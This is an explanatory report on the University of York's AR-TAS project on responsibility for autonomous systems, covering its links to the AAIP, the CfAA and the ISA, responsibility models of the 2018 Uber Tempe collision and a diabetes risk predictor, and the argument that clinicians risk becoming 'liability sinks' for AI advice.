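# AR-TAS and York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Centre for Assuring Autonomy and Institute for Safe Autonomy

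## The York organisations and how AR-TAS joined them

Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) was a research project at the University of York on who is responsible for what autonomous systems do. An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a person controlling each one, such as a driverless car or software that recommends treatment for a patient. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's public research funder, gave the project a 30-month grant of £700,000, starting in January 2022. Its computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers aimed to develop a method that a manufacturer, hospital or regulator could use to show who is responsible for such a system's decisions, and why.

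Five of the eight people on AR-TAS's staff also held posts in a larger York body, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). The AAIP was a £12m programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, funded mostly by the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The partnership behind it continues as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), launched in April 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the CfAA as the present form of the foundation's work with York. The Institute for Safe Autonomy (ISA) is York's institute and laboratory building for robotics.

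### A programme, a grant and a building

The AAIP was the first of the York organisations. In 2016 the foundation reviewed robotics and autonomous systems and concluded that the difficulty of assuring and regulating them, especially for safety, was one of the biggest obstacles to gaining their benefits. The University of York (2017) announced the AAIP in response on 9 November 2017. John McDermid, a York professor of software engineering, would lead the programme, with £10m from the foundation and £2m from the university. It was to start in January 2018 and run for an initial five years. According to Kelly's September 2018 slides, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, York's share was for management and leadership.

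Much of the programme's work was meant to happen outside York. It paid for "demonstrators", projects that tested safety methods on real or prototype systems. The first five included construction machinery in Sweden and medication management in a Derby intensive care unit. By the time the programme closed in 2023, it had funded 26 demonstrators and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

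AR-TAS was a research grant, and a small one by comparison. It was funded through a call that UKRI opened in February 2021 under its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, a £33.7m investment with a central hub and several research "nodes", each working on one aspect of trustworthiness (UKRI, 2021). The call offered £3m for up to four projects on responsibility, at £400,000 to £700,000 each, and York's award was at the top of that range. UKRI wanted design methods and models to help people identify who is responsible for what, and it told applicants to leave aside the broader agenda of responsible research and innovation. It also required every winning project to refer to the TAS programme in its title, which is why AR-TAS's name includes "TAS". The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2021) dates the announcement of the award to 24 November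 2021.

The ISA is both an institute and a building. York announced it in 2019 as the York Global Initiative for Safe Autonomy, a £35m facility that would build on the AAIP's expertise, according to the University of York's *AAIP part of new £35m research facility for safety of robotics*. A Research England scheme for university buildings funded it, with support from Lloyd's Register Foundation, industrial partners and private donors. Construction finished in 2022, according to the University of York's *The York Institute for Safe Autonomy*, and the building has a rooftop laboratory and desks for up to 100 people. The institute formally launched on 20 February 2024, when the University of York (2024) gave the cost as £45m.

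### Safety cases and responsibility gaps

AR-TAS mainly took from safety engineering the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that drives itself on motorways in dry weather, the top claim is that the car does this acceptably safely. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence. Road-test logs support the claim that the function will not switch on in rain or on a side street. Track trials support the claim that the car sees a stationary lorry in time to stop, even with one sensor blinded. Simulator studies support the claim that the driver can take over in the seconds allowed. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can examine the weakest part of the argument, for example by asking whether the volunteers in the simulator were more alert than a driver two hours into a journey.

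None of this proves that the car is safe. Ibrahim Habli, the York computer scientist who led AR-TAS, gave that limit as the reason for borrowing the device. In *AI & Taking Responsibility*, a podcast recorded in May 2023, he told Riley that nobody can prove either safety or an allocation of responsibility, and that in both cases people have to present an argument and evidence and let others test them. AR-TAS therefore promised a "responsibility assurance case" as its main output. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* defines this as an argument, backed by evidence, that the tracing and allocation of responsibility for a system "has been addressed, is sufficient and is complete".

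The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* describes tracing responsibility as starting from something the system did and working back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating responsibility happens beforehand, when people settle who has which duties during the system's life and who would be morally responsible or legally liable for its various outcomes. For the self-driving car, an investigator who works back from a crash to the engineer who chose the takeover time is tracing responsibility, while a contract that gives a named team the duty to check that figure before launch allocates it.

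Both jobs run into the responsibility gap, a situation in which a system causes harm and no person or institution seems to meet the conditions for bearing responsibility. Two conditions matter most for moral responsibility. The person must have had relevant control over what happened, and must have known enough about it and its likely consequences. In the motorway crash, the driver was not steering. The engineers had trained a neural network whose behaviour in that particular scene they could not have foreseen. All of them helped to cause the collision, yet it is hard to say that any of them deserves the blame. (Ignorance through negligence is no excuse, so a gap does not open merely because somebody failed to look.)

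It is debatable how new the problem is. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who led a sister project at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out on the same podcast that people have always acted without full knowledge or control, and that moral and legal practice has found ways to hold them responsible anyway. York's plan does not depend on settling this question. York set out to find where gaps *appear* to arise, so it could still conclude that some of them are only failures to write down who was supposed to do what.

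### The groundwork in *Mind the Gaps*

Most of these ideas were in print before UKRI opened its call. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019; print volume dated 2020), an article in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined the safety of autonomous systems from engineering, ethical and legal perspectives. Four of its six authors later became AR-TAS investigators: Habli, McDermid, the lawyer Phillip Morgan and the ethicist Zoe Porter. The other two were Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch and Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary. The AAIP partly funded the work.

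The article describes three gaps that build on one another. The engineering gap is the "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. One of the two case studies is AI Clinician, a program that advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. Doctors intend to treat and cure the patient. The program uses 48 variables from the electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends a dose based only on that state, not on the patient's history. A doctor at the bedside might see that the patient already has too much fluid, but the program may keep recommending more because the record does not capture some fluid losses. Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty. Engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour in full, since the machine can learn behaviour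 that nobody knows how to write down, but they have to show that what it learned matches what they meant.

The ethical gap follows fairly directly from this. If a manufacturer could not fully specify the system, its behaviour may not reflect the manufacturer's intentions, which weakens the control condition. If nobody could predict how the system would behave in a changing environment, the knowledge condition weakens too. The gap is narrower for AI Clinician than for a driverless car because a doctor makes the final decision, though a busy doctor may stop questioning the advice.

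The legal gap arises because vicarious liability does not cover machines. Under this rule of English law, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. A machine is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the wrong for which the employer would have to pay. The injured person must instead show that the employer was personally at fault, or sue the manufacturer, who has a defence if the defect arose after the product left the factory. That defence is a serious obstacle when the system goes on learning. The victim may well bear the loss, and businesses have a reason to replace people with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. Parliament had dealt with automated vehicles in 2018 by making insurers liable. For all other systems, the article proposes a statute that would make the user liable as if the system were an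 employee.

Burton and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the ethical gap, and its limits help to explain what AR-TAS was for. They suggested that mixed teams of engineers, domain experts and lawyers use "reflective equilibrium", a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. A team might use it to decide whether a car should ever cross a solid white line to get past an obstacle. They acknowledged that this helps only with harm that comes from the design, not with what goes wrong afterwards. They also suggested, among closing proposals they called largely aspirational, that a safety case should show how moral and legal responsibility is divided between manufacturer, operator and user.

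That is close to a one-line description of the responsibility assurance case. AR-TAS proposed to turn it into a method and extend it beyond design to deployment and accident investigation. The link from the article to AR-TAS is inferred from their shared authors and shared idea, but the inference is strong, and the project's later work cites the article. An earlier York paper, *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, by Porter, Habli and colleagues, had brought the question to safety engineers. It had one co-author from the vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA and one from the missile maker MBDA, and Kelly's slides show both on the AAIP's team in 2018.

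### Who worked on both

The University of York's *Project team* page gives the AR-TAS staff and most of their other posts.

| Person | Field | Post in AR-TAS | Post in the AAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Habli | Safety-critical systems | Principal investigator | Co-leader of research |
| John McDermid | Software engineering | Co-investigator | Director |
| Zoe Porter | Ethics | Researcher co-investigator | Research associate |
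| Philippa Ryan | Safety-critical software | Researcher co-investigator | Research fellow |
| Joanna Al-Qaddoumi | Law | Research associate | Research associate |
| Phillip Morgan | Law | Co-investigator | None listed |
| Paul Noordhof | Philosophy | Co-investigator | None listed |
| Annette Zimmermann | Philosophy | Co-investigator | None listed |

The AAIP's director and one of its research leaders were investigators on the AR-TAS grant, and the three researchers under them all held AAIP posts. Ryan's job was the most clearly shared, as York described Ryan's fellowship as belonging to both AR-TAS and the AAIP. Before the fellowship, Ryan had written assurance cases in industry for nuclear, defence and medical systems.

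The three people without AAIP posts came from other departments and brought expertise that a safety programme would ordinarily lack. Morgan specialises in vicarious liability, the doctrine at the centre of the liability gap. Noordhof had just published a book on causation, and Zimmermann works on the ethics and politics of machine learning. The division between the groups was not sharp, since Morgan had already written *Mind the Gaps* with AAIP support, and Porter, whose AAIP post was in computer science, had a doctorate in philosophy. Al-Qaddoumi's affiliation varies by source. York's staff page lists the AAIP and the computer science department, while *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists York Law School.

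Lloyd's Register Foundation was also one of AR-TAS's partner organisations, and its director of technologies sat on the project's panel of experts. York's safety engineers also worked elsewhere in the TAS programme. Habli was an investigator on its resilience node, and Richard Hawkins, who had been on the AAIP's team since at least 2018, handled assurance for RAILS, an Oxford-led project on responsibility.

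### Three levels of work

The University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* describes the three levels at which York planned AR-TAS.

At the conceptual level, philosophers and lawyers would define the kinds of responsibility (causal, role, moral and legal) and identify the agents involved and where there seemed to be gaps in responsibility. Habli told Riley in 2023, well over a year into the grant, that the team was still working on this and trying to agree on definitions across the disciplines. At the assurance level, the team would adapt methods from the technical assurance of high-risk systems so that people could have justified confidence in an allocation of responsibility. The practical level was for engineers who, as Habli put it, have no time for the theory and want to know exactly what to do. It would give them a step-by-step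 method for design, operation and accident investigation, which partners in industry and health care would try on real cases.

The plan and the staff list suggest that the UKRI grant brought in the philosophy and law and paid for time to apply them to responsibility, while the AAIP supplied safety engineers, experience with assurance arguments and a network of outside organisations. This division of work is an inference from grants, job titles and published papers. York's descriptions of the two bodies do not state it, and the award announcement describes the AAIP in its notes to editors without giving it any task in AR-TAS.

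Acknowledgements offer some support for this. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a mostly conceptual paper, credits only the AR-TAS grant. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical systems, credits both the grant and the AAIP. This is direct evidence that both funded at least one piece of work, though it doesn't show how much each paid. Two papers are also weak evidence for a general rule.

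The AAIP worked on ethical assurance as well as engineering. The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes a demonstrator that combined this ethical work with research at the Alan Turing Institute and the TAS programme's hub. Kelly's 2018 list of critical barriers to assurance had already included accident investigation, the acceptance of risk and the handover of control between machine and human, all of which raise questions of responsibility. High-risk industries had used safety cases for years before the AAIP, and York had been doing research and training in safety for three decades when the programme began. AR-TAS took its use of safety cases from that tradition, through people the AAIP employed.

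### When the grant ran and where the team worked

UKRI required all grants under its call to start on 1 January 2022 and run for 30 months, so AR-TAS was scheduled to end on 30 June 2024. It may have ended later. UKRI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances, but the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* gives an end date of 31 October 2024 for Vallor's project, which was funded under the same call and had the same planned length. On the original schedule, AR-TAS overlapped with the last two years of the AAIP and continued for about six months after it ended.

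There is no sign that AR-TAS used the ISA's laboratories. None of York's accounts of either the project or the institute mentions the other. The team had little need of a robotics laboratory, since its work consisted of definitions, diagrams and arguments, and UKRI's call excluded any item of equipment worth more than £10,000. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* gives all eight authors' addresses as the computer science department, the philosophy department or the law school.

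Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* gives Habli's title as research director of the AAIP "at the Institute for Safe Autonomy". This places the programme, and so probably some of the people on AR-TAS, in the institute's building while the grant was running. The ISA has room for lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and some of the project's meetings and writing may well have happened there. But the institute is connected to AR-TAS through the AAIP's staff, and nothing suggests that the institute itself took part in the research.

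## Responsibility models of the Tempe collision and a diabetes predictor

AR-TAS produced a method for diagramming who is responsible for what in an AI system, so that safety engineers can spot tasks assigned to nobody, or to someone who cannot realistically do them. Ryan and four York co-authors described it in *What's my role?*, posted in January 2024. They tried it on the fatal 2018 collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and on a program that predicts complications of diabetes.

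The definitions come from philosophy and law, while the diagrams and checking procedure come from safety engineering. Ryan took the definitions from the 2023 version of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. Porter and colleagues then based their diagrams on Ryan's for the version published in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* in July 2025.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor is an AI system, a person or an institution. An occurrence is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, and an asterisk marks decisions, actions and omissions that came from a machine. "Is responsible for" has four senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

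- Causal responsibility: A was *a* cause of O, though not necessarily the main one. The test they suggest is whether A's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring O about.
- Role-responsibility: A's role carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O.
- Legal liability: the law can punish A for O or make A pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility: O is "attributable" to A if A caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A is also "accountable", and so deserves blame, if A fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect of each other.

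Liability for an outcome requires causal responsibility for it, and so does moral attributability. Liability also requires a legal duty, and moral accountability requires a moral duty or standard that the actor failed to meet. None of these conditions is sufficient, so an investigator can say that an engineer's decision helped to cause a crash without implying that the engineer is to blame. But people tend to take the word "cause" to imply blame, and NHS England advises its patient safety investigators not to use it at all.

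Ryan notes that an employer can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm, which is an exception to the link between causation and liability. Porter and colleagues mention vicarious liability but leave it out of their liability diagram, and their conditions for liability fit negligence best.

An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but on this account it can't have duties, be liable or be morally responsible. It can't be liable because no legal system treats it as a legal person. It can't be morally responsible because it isn't a voluntary actor, meaning it can't choose to act otherwise. (Other philosophers reach the same conclusion from AI's lack of consciousness or understanding.) Porter and colleagues treat this mostly as a starting assumption. In practice, it means an inquiry must look beyond the machine, and a company can't hand over its moral duties to one.

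They apply the definitions to an invented collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses its connection to an operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt on its camera lenses keeps the software from classifying another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator had no means of signalling the ship to steer away, so failing to do so is not morally attributable to the operator. Failing to alert the other crew might be, if the operator could have alerted them. The ship's owner could have had the cameras maintained, and could probably have foreseen what would happen otherwise, so the deaths are plausibly attributable to the owner.

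### How to build and check a model

Ryan's diagrams adapt a notation that Russell Lock and colleagues published in 2009 for tasks people carry out during operations, such as managing a fire. The York version adds the four senses of responsibility and covers the people who develop and regulate a system as well as those who operate it.

A team of specialists, which might include engineers, lawyers and clinicians, first lists the actors, then the tasks and resources involved in operating the system. A resource is something that one actor produces and another uses, such as a warning, a dataset or a software library. The team then works back to the development tasks that the operation depends on. It draws all of this as a diagram of planned roles, with arrows showing who has each task, who uses the result and who is subordinate to whom.

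Next, the team goes through the diagram with "guidewords", prompts for thinking about what could go wrong. They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established safety technique in which engineers ask, for example, what would happen if a chemical process received "too much" of an ingredient. McDermid, the AAIP's director, had published in the 1990s on using HAZOP for computer systems. No established list existed for responsibilities, so Ryan and the co-authors wrote one. "Missing" prompts the team to ask whether anyone does the task at all, and "late" whether it happens in time to be useful. "Overloaded" is for an actor with too many tasks or one that is too heavy, and "misassigned" is for a task given to the wrong actor, perhaps someone without the training. The other guidewords are "insufficient", "duplicated" and "incorrect".

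Finally, the team redraws the diagram with the failures marked, so that "warning of collision" becomes "(late) warning of collision". The labels on the arrows also change. A machine that had the task of giving the warning becomes a cause of the late warning, and a person who had a task may become morally responsible or liable for how it went. When the team does this before any accident, it may need several redrawn diagrams, one for each way things could go wrong, and it may add tasks to prevent those failures.

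### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost the information about her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going, and its warning came late. Uber had deactivated the car's automated braking and relied on a safety driver to intervene, but the driver was distracted and reacted too late.

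In Ryan's diagram of planned roles, the driving system's task is to warn of a collision and the driver's is to watch for one. Uber has to analyse the risks of its experimental system and monitor the driver's attention. It also has a moral obligation to maintain a "just" safety culture, in which staff can report problems without fear of blame. The regulator is above Uber in the diagram, although Uber's safety assessment was voluntary.

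The redrawn diagram marks the warning as late, and the driver's monitoring, Uber's risk analysis and Uber's safety culture as insufficient. It also shows that the weak risk analysis affected how well the driving system performed, which led to the late warning and so left the driver less time to react. Uber had also underestimated automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they trust a machine, and so had not monitored the driver properly. The driver was the last protection against a collision after several others had failed.

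Ryan and the co-authors took most of the facts from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report and set them beside the legal outcomes:

| Finding | Actor | Contributed to the collision? | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
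| Deactivated automated braking | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Lack of safety culture | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
| Lack of oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they cite the case as a real example of a "liability sink", a person who bears liability for faults that arose elsewhere.

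The diagram organises what investigators had already found, and the paper acknowledges that it was drawn with knowledge of the accident. Its moral labels are more debatable. In the diagram, the driver is accountable, and so blameworthy, for the poor monitoring, while Uber is morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis. The paper's reason is that staff were under great pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns, so the poor analysis was possibly not voluntary. But much of this pressure came from inside Uber. It might excuse the engineers, but it is hard to see how it excuses their employer. On this point the diagram treats the company more leniently than the driver, which is the imbalance the method was meant to expose.

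### Answerability in the 2025 version

Ryan, Porter and colleagues modelled the case again in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (2025), this time grounding moral responsibility in answerability, an idea they took from the philosopher Angela Smith. An actor is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask that actor to justify it. Whether the actor then deserves blame depends on the reasons given. The team had come to think, partly from talking to safety practitioners, that attributability and accountability could be "overly condemnatory and restrictive".

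Uber is now answerable for its risk analysis, and individuals inside the company might cite the pressure to deliver as a justification. This is a clear improvement because it separates the company's responsibility from any excuse its staff may have.

Answerability also has less demanding conditions. Ryan and colleagues list moral agency and some causal contribution, but not control or knowledge, the two conditions whose absence creates a responsibility gap. An actor could presumably still plead a lack of control or knowledge as a justification. The weaker conditions make it easier to find somebody who is answerable, but the diagram then gives less information about who is to blame.

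The York team did not settle on one account of moral responsibility. The journal version of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, from the same year, keeps attributability and accountability. Answerability was also central to Vallor's Edinburgh project. Vallor told Riley in 2023 that the project aimed to make whole systems answerable, including the people and organisations in them.

The other main change to the Tempe case is the treatment of the pedestrian, Herzberg. The 2024 paper left her out of the diagrams because she had no task in the system, and listed the treatment of such third parties as future work. The 2025 version includes other road users among the planned roles, with the responsibility to follow the rules of the road and watch for collisions. The redrawn diagram includes Herzberg as a cause because, according to the accident report, she had crossed illegally and unsafely at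 night, possibly impaired by drugs. Ryan and colleagues add that she would have been answerable had she survived. This seems to make answerability depend partly on whether a person survives, which is awkward for a method of investigating fatal accidents.

The 2024 paper credits the AAIP along with the AR-TAS grant, and the 2025 paper credits the CfAA along with the same grant. Ryan, Porter, McDermid and Habli listed York's computer science department as their affiliation in 2024 and the CfAA in 2025. Phillip Morgan, a lawyer whose comments the 2024 paper acknowledges, is an author of the 2025 paper.

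### The diabetes predictor

The second case was a system that York researchers were still building, so the analysis could influence its design. The program uses recent test results to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. It is meant as a second opinion during a consultation, and the clinician is free to disregard it. It also lists the measurements that most influenced each prediction.

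Ryan and colleagues report that, among training records that gave the patient's background, those from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, against about 5% for the others. The researchers don't know exactly why, but they suggest that clinics may test and record differently and that people in deprived areas may have more difficulty getting health care. The imbalance and the missing values make the program more likely to be wrong about deprived patients. As a result, a patient at high risk may go untreated, or one who isn't may be treated unnecessarily.

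Nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system. Clinical staff kept the records to treat patients, and developers later used them for training. One missed test barely changes the whole dataset, so it would be hard to call any single clinician a significant cause of the bias. This is a real responsibility gap, and it comes from the reuse of the data rather than from any opacity in machine learning.

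When Ryan and co-authors applied the guidewords in 2024, they added several tasks. One was to assess the software tools used to build the predictor, which might contain undetected bugs. Another was for the developer to check the quality of the training data and compensate for its faults where possible. The diagram also had a task without an owner, defining good practice in developing medical AI, because no established guidance existed. The 2025 paper assumes that the health regulator has this task.

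Many of the other safeguards depended on the clinician. When a prediction is wrong or conflicts with the clinician's opinion, the clinician is supposed to use the program's explanation, talk to the patient and rely on clinical expertise. Ryan and the co-authors recognised that these tasks could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the predictor may have increased the clinician's burden of risk rather than reduced it. This is probably the most useful result in either paper, because it shows how safeguards that are each sensible can together push risk onto one person.

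The safeguards are also partly circular. Explanations are meant to protect against misleading predictions, but according to another line of the same analysis, they may add little insight because the same measurements can influence a "high" and a "low" prediction in similar ways. The remedy given for poor explanations is again clinical expertise.

The 2025 analysis focuses on the bias and includes a task for the developer called "Compensation for bias". The developer would use imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. A developer who does only part of this is answerable for insufficient training of the system, but may have a good justification if they reduced the bias as far as possible and were open about what remained.

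The new task assigns some of the work to people with the skills to do it. But in the same diagram, the remaining bias can still lead to a wrong prediction and then to wrong treatment, for which the clinician is answerable and potentially liable. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician in effect acts as a liability sink. They reply that clinicians can at least use the model to see where the risk comes from and so question predictions for deprived patients. This works only if clinicians see the model or a summary of it. Having to question these predictions also makes the program least useful for the patients whom the data already represent worst.

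Because the program is a black box, nobody can establish an unequivocal causal link between faults in the training data and poor performance, according to the paper. The arrow from the data to the wrong treatment is therefore a hypothesis, and an investigator might not be able to confirm it even after a patient was harmed.

### Outside testing and the missing assurance case

The published tests of the models are weaker than the real-world case studies with outside partners that the University of York announced in 2021. York researchers drew and assessed both sets of diagrams, one of an accident whose causes were already public and the other of their own software. The 2024 paper reports that expert and peer review has validated the work to some degree. According to the 2025 paper, initial feedback from experts was positive, but a formal study with safety practitioners in industry, or a trial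 on a real safety case, would still be valuable. No outside use or evaluation of the method seems to have been published, although a company could have tried it privately.

The paper also acknowledges that the method has no firm criteria for deciding when an actor is morally responsible rather than just a cause, and no way to weigh one actor's contribution against another's. These are serious omissions. Few people would dispute that both Uber and the driver contributed to Herzberg's death, and the harder question is how much responsibility each bears.

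The responsibility assurance case that AR-TAS promised as its main output does not appear to have been published. In July 2026 the University of York's project page still described it in the future tense. White Rose Research Online's list of Ibrahim Habli's publications, which had 94 entries in March 2026, includes a safety case for AI-assisted diagnosis of prostate cancer and a paper on building an ethics assurance case for voice agents in health care. Judging by their titles, none of the articles, working papers or conference papers on the list from 2022 onwards is a responsibility assurance case.

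The York team had already adapted assurance cases to ethics in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), which gives a reusable structure for arguing that a particular system is ethically acceptable in its intended setting. For responsibility, the team published diagrams that a developer can include as evidence in an ordinary safety case. In 2024 Ryan and co-authors planned to develop a safety-case framework that would incorporate the responsibility models, but the 2025 paper does not contain one.

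A diagram can show that each listed task has an owner. An assurance case would also have to argue that these are the right owners and that the list leaves out nothing important. AR-TAS had promised an argument that the allocation was "complete", but both papers say it is infeasible to document and link every decision that could affect safety. The list could then only be complete enough for a stated purpose, and neither paper explains how a regulator would judge that.

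## Partners in health care, driving and regulation

The University of York listed seven outside partners for AR-TAS's case studies. Three worked in health care: Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust; NHS Digital, which ran national IT systems for the health service in England; and Ufonia, whose AI assistant telephones patients. HORIBA MIRA and the self-driving car company Wayve came from the vehicle industry. The other two were Lloyd's Register Foundation and Sheffield Robotics, a university research centre. The partners were to take "a leading role in defining and conducting" the case studies.

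A separate advisory panel had ten experts. Six were academics in law or philosophy, and the others worked for NASA's Ames research centre, Jaguar Land Rover, NHS Digital and Lloyd's Register Foundation. Of these four organisations, only NHS Digital and the foundation also had an announced part in the case studies. But when the University of York announced the grant, it mentioned the foundation only among the supporting experts, so the foundation's part in the case studies may have been small from the start.

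At least four partners already had ties to the AAIP: Bradford, HORIBA MIRA, NHS Digital and the foundation. Being listed as a partner shows only that an organisation had agreed to take part. Bradford's work with York is by far the best documented and dealt directly with responsibility.

### Bradford before AR-TAS

Tom Lawton, who co-wrote *Mind the Gaps*, is a consultant in critical care and anaesthesia. He became Bradford's head of clinical AI and an AAIP fellow. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) returned to that article's sepsis program, AI Clinician, and argued that leaving the final decision to a doctor does not secure accountability. If doctors work out the treatment for themselves, the program adds little. If they accept its advice blindly, they have even less of the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires. Safety engineers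 face a version of the same dilemma, because they can no longer assess the program on its own when its safety depends on how the doctor responds to it.

Habli and colleagues concluded that any assessment of moral accountability for harm to a patient should include the developers and safety engineers. They also wanted safety cases to change in response to evidence from actual use. The article did not cover legal liability. The AAIP publicised it in April 2020, but this does not establish that the programme paid for the work.

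In 2019 the trust opened a command centre at Bradford Royal Infirmary, with screens that update every three minutes to show bed capacity, unfinished discharge tasks and patients who may be deteriorating. The National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, paid for an evaluation. *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre* (McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues, 2022), which Habli and Lawton co-wrote, sets out the plan.

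The results were mixed. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compared about 204,000 emergency admissions in Bradford with 291,000 at nearby hospitals in Calderdale and Huddersfield, which had no command centre. Mortality fell in Bradford, but it fell by at least as much at the other hospitals. The best evidence of a benefit is that readmissions within 72 hours fell in Bradford for most of the period while they rose elsewhere. But when the researchers modelled the screens and software alone, without the wider reorganisation of patient flow, they found no significant effect. The pandemic also began about three months after the centre fully opened, which makes any effect hard to isolate.

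Habli contributed to this result, which came from a hospital that was an AR-TAS partner. But it concerns safety rather than responsibility, and the trust opened the command centre more than two years before AR-TAS began.

### How a doctor becomes a liability sink

Bradford and the AAIP turned to legal responsibility in Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project that the University of York's *AI in the real world* (2022) announced on 3 November 2022. The MPS Foundation paid for the project. The foundation is part of the Medical Protection Society (MPS), a membership organisation that helps doctors with negligence claims and other legal problems.

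The project's best-known argument is in Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The article's repository entry lists the MPS grant as its only funding. The article argues from how AI is designed and how the law works, and does not report an experiment. The authors last checked several of its web references on the day York announced the grant, so they had probably drafted much of it before the project's research began.

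Their example is a hypothetical program, separate from York's diabetes predictor, that recommends treatment for diabetes. The program reads a patient's electronic record and recommends starting insulin. The doctor considers this recommendation alongside the patient's circumstances and wishes, then accepts it or decides differently. Developers have a commercial reason to offer the program as support for a doctor, since approval is cheaper and quicker than for a diagnostic system. NHS guidance also requires a health professional to make the final decision.

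The doctor may not be well placed to make that decision. The program might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the doctor might not know this. Its recommendation could also make the doctor doubt a correct judgement. If the doctor follows bad advice and the patient is harmed, the patient has to decide whom to sue.

A patient would find it difficult to claim against the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Even when hardware is supplied, the Act doesn't cover later updates or learning. The patient would have to prove a defect in a system that even experts may not understand, and the producer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Suing the developer for negligence has similar problems.

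A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, because the doctor was the last person in the chain and causation is easier to show. The hospital can pay, but it is vicariously liable only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training in using the program, but these are harder to prove. A doctor who is held liable can seek a contribution from the developer, but must show that the developer is liable too, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

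Lawton and colleagues conclude that the doctor may absorb liability for advice that the doctor could neither control nor fully understand. They add that doctors often blame themselves after an incident, even when the fault was in the organisation, and that it is hard to learn from an error that nobody can explain. Many doctors might simply turn the program off. (Lawton's declaration of interests lists a lecture fee and describes him as "a potential liability sink".)

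### The proposed remedies and the objections

Lawton and colleagues discuss an existing proposal for insurance schemes that pool the risk between clinicians and software companies, but their main proposal is to change what the program does. Instead of recommending insulin, it could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient would then decide together. A more advanced program could talk to the patient about their worries about insulin, then reach a decision with the patient and doctor. The doctor would still be liable for the decision but would understand it better. Lawton and colleagues also want product liability law to cover software that gives defective information, and to deal with the difficulty of proving causation.

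The change in design probably helps less than the change in law. A wrong prediction can mislead a doctor just as a wrong recommendation can. Ryan and colleagues acknowledged that York's diabetes predictor still leaves the clinician as a liability sink, even though it does not recommend treatments.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2023) argues that it matters who is liable even if the doctor's employer usually pays. A lawsuit can still damage the doctor professionally and personally, the paper argues, and a developer that is never liable has little financial reason to make its system safer than profit requires.

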